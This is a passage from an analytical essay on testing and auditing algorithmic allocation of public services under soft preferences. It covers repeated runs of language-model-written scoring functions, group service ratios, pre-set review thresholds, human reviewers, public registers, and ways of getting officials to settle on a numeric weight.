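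The agency needs to run the model repeatedly because the same sentence can produce very different weights, as it did in the Decision-Language Model's functions for the oldest women. If one run in 20 produces an extreme weight, the agency needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It would be simpler to have the model write the function once, test that function and then freeze it. Officials would then approve a fixed formula instead of a sentence that the model might interpret differently each time. When the model picks people directly, there is no function to freeze, so the system needs repeated testing for as long as it is in use.

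The agency also needs to test different capacities and populations. It can rerun both versions with half and double the usual number of places, and with applicants from another year or region. Gemini's bonus for Gujarati speakers could pass every test on a sample without any Gujarati speakers, so the test population must include every group the formula could affect. If the records contain too few people from a group, the agency can add invented cases.

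For features that the clause doesn't mention, the agency should compare each group's share served with and without the preference. A convenient measure, used in *Bi-Level Contextual Bandits for Individualized Resource Allocation under Delayed Feedback* (2025), is the rate at which a group receives the service divided by the average rate for everyone. In the target split of 54.5 to 45.5, the two groups' figures are 1.09 and 0.91. The agency should also check combinations of features. In the reconstruction of VORTEX's simulation, high-income mothers with little education lost nearly all their calls, and totals by income alone would not have shown this.

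Finally, the agency has to decide before the test which results would trigger a review. Otherwise, people who like the preference can explain away any result. For a target of 1.2, the limits might be:

| Measure | Expected | Review if |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of chances | 1.2 | Below 1.1 or above 1.25 |
| Places that change hands, out of 100 | 4 or 5 | More than 6 |
| Share served of any group the clause doesn't mention | Almost unchanged | It rises or falls by more than a tenth |
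| Groups left with no places | None | Any |

These numbers are illustrations, but the limit of 1.25 matches the four-fifths rule that American regulators use in employment. They treat it as a warning sign when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, which means the highest rate is more than 1.25 times the lower one. Staying below this limit doesn't make an open preference for a protected group lawful. Small groups will also cross such limits by chance when a service has few places, so the agency should combine results from several rounds before drawing conclusions about them.

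After the launch, the system can keep producing a second list without the preference, alongside the real one. This takes little extra computation if the scores already exist. The comparison becomes less exact over time, because past calls change people's behaviour and the second list no longer shows what would have happened without any preference. To measure the long-term effect, the agency would have to run the two versions in randomly chosen districts, or simulate the alternative from the start.

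### What reviewers and registers can catch

Human reviewers are the usual safeguard, but they can notice only what is in the records they see. SAHELI's health workers saw the mothers on their own lists and not those just below the cut-off. Suppose a worker gets 50 names at random, and a slight preference raises the expected number from the named group from 25 to 27. Chance typically moves that number by three or four, so no worker could detect the change. A jump from 25 to 45 would be obvious if the worker knew which feature to look at and what number was usual.

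Reviewers can also change the result. Herlihy and colleagues note that many clinicians find it distressing to refuse someone a beneficial treatment outright, and that some improvise alternatives. Such exceptions may be humane, but the list then no longer shows who got help, so the agency should test the final allocation as well as the software's output.

In the public programmes, counting outcomes by group worked better than inspecting the rule. The counts revealed errors that expert modelling of the lung score and pre-launch tests in Amsterdam had missed, and they showed that Boston's published priority had little effect.

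Public registers have a weaker record in these cases. Amsterdam's outdated entry in the Dutch register didn't alert anyone to the effect on full-time parents, which journalists uncovered. This is only one entry, and registers may help in ways that go unrecorded, for example by telling journalists which systems exist. The cases also can't show how often caseworkers spot a bad list and fix it, because nobody would report it.

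A register would be more useful for soft preferences if each entry included the exact clause, the current weight and the capacity. Each entry should also state how many people in each group were served with the preference and how many would have been served without it. The date of the last test would let readers see when the figures are out of date.

### When officials can't agree on a number

The main practical objection is that officials use words like "slightly" because they have no number in mind. Xiong and Tambe argue that specifying trade-off weights is a significant burden for people who think about their preferences qualitatively. They are right about weights, since few programme managers could say whether they want a λ of 0.6 or 0.8. But a manager can compare two lists and say that 55 calls out of 100 seems slight and 75 does not.

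Çelebi and Flynn suggest three ways to find out what officials value. An agency can ask them directly, have them choose between many pairs of allocations, or infer their values from past decisions. Choosing between pairs is probably the most practical for a soft preference. The pairs should show who would lose a place as well as who would gain one, since an official who sees only the gains may ask for too strong a preference. Past decisions are a poor guide if the official is trying to correct them.

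Officials may also each know what they want but disagree with one another. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to narrow such disputes. The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules in *Balancing Act*'s adjudicator are three points on a continuous scale, which runs from counting only total welfare to counting only the welfare of the worst-off group. A small change along the scale can produce a very different allocation, but many points lead to similar ones. The paper's program therefore looks for a short list of plans, called a portfolio, that contains a nearly optimal plan for every point.

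In a test based on ARMMAN's programme, a single well-chosen plan achieved at least 92.4% of the best possible result at every point on the scale. With two plans to choose from, the figure was 98.2%, and with seven it was almost 100%. A plan picked at random achieved 47.9% at its worst point. Officials who disagreed in principle might therefore have only two plans to argue about, with charts showing each plan's effects by age and education.

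"Best possible" here means the best among a limited set of plans that the team had already trained. The scale treats all groups alike, so it covers disagreements about equality but not about how much to favour a named group. An agency could apply this idea to soft preferences by preparing plans with ratios of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 and showing officials the resulting lists. If two lists were nearly identical, officials would not need to debate which of those two ratios to use.

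If disagreement remains, the agency can ask each official privately for a preferred split and use the median. With answers of 50, 52, 55, 60 and 90 places for the named group, the median is 55. The official who wants 90 can't raise the median by asking for 100, though that would raise an average. The agency also has a record of who chose the number and how, although using the median doesn't make the decision right.

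A list of people to call requires a number. If officials don't choose it, the language model or whoever wrote its prompt will, and the people who miss out will have nobody to ask why it was chosen. Some officials will still prefer to say only "slightly", and they may have good reasons. Opponents can attack a number, as they did Michigan's 20 points in court, and people who all support "slightly" may split over a figure like 1.2. Boston's compromise on walk zones collapsed soon after researchers measured it.
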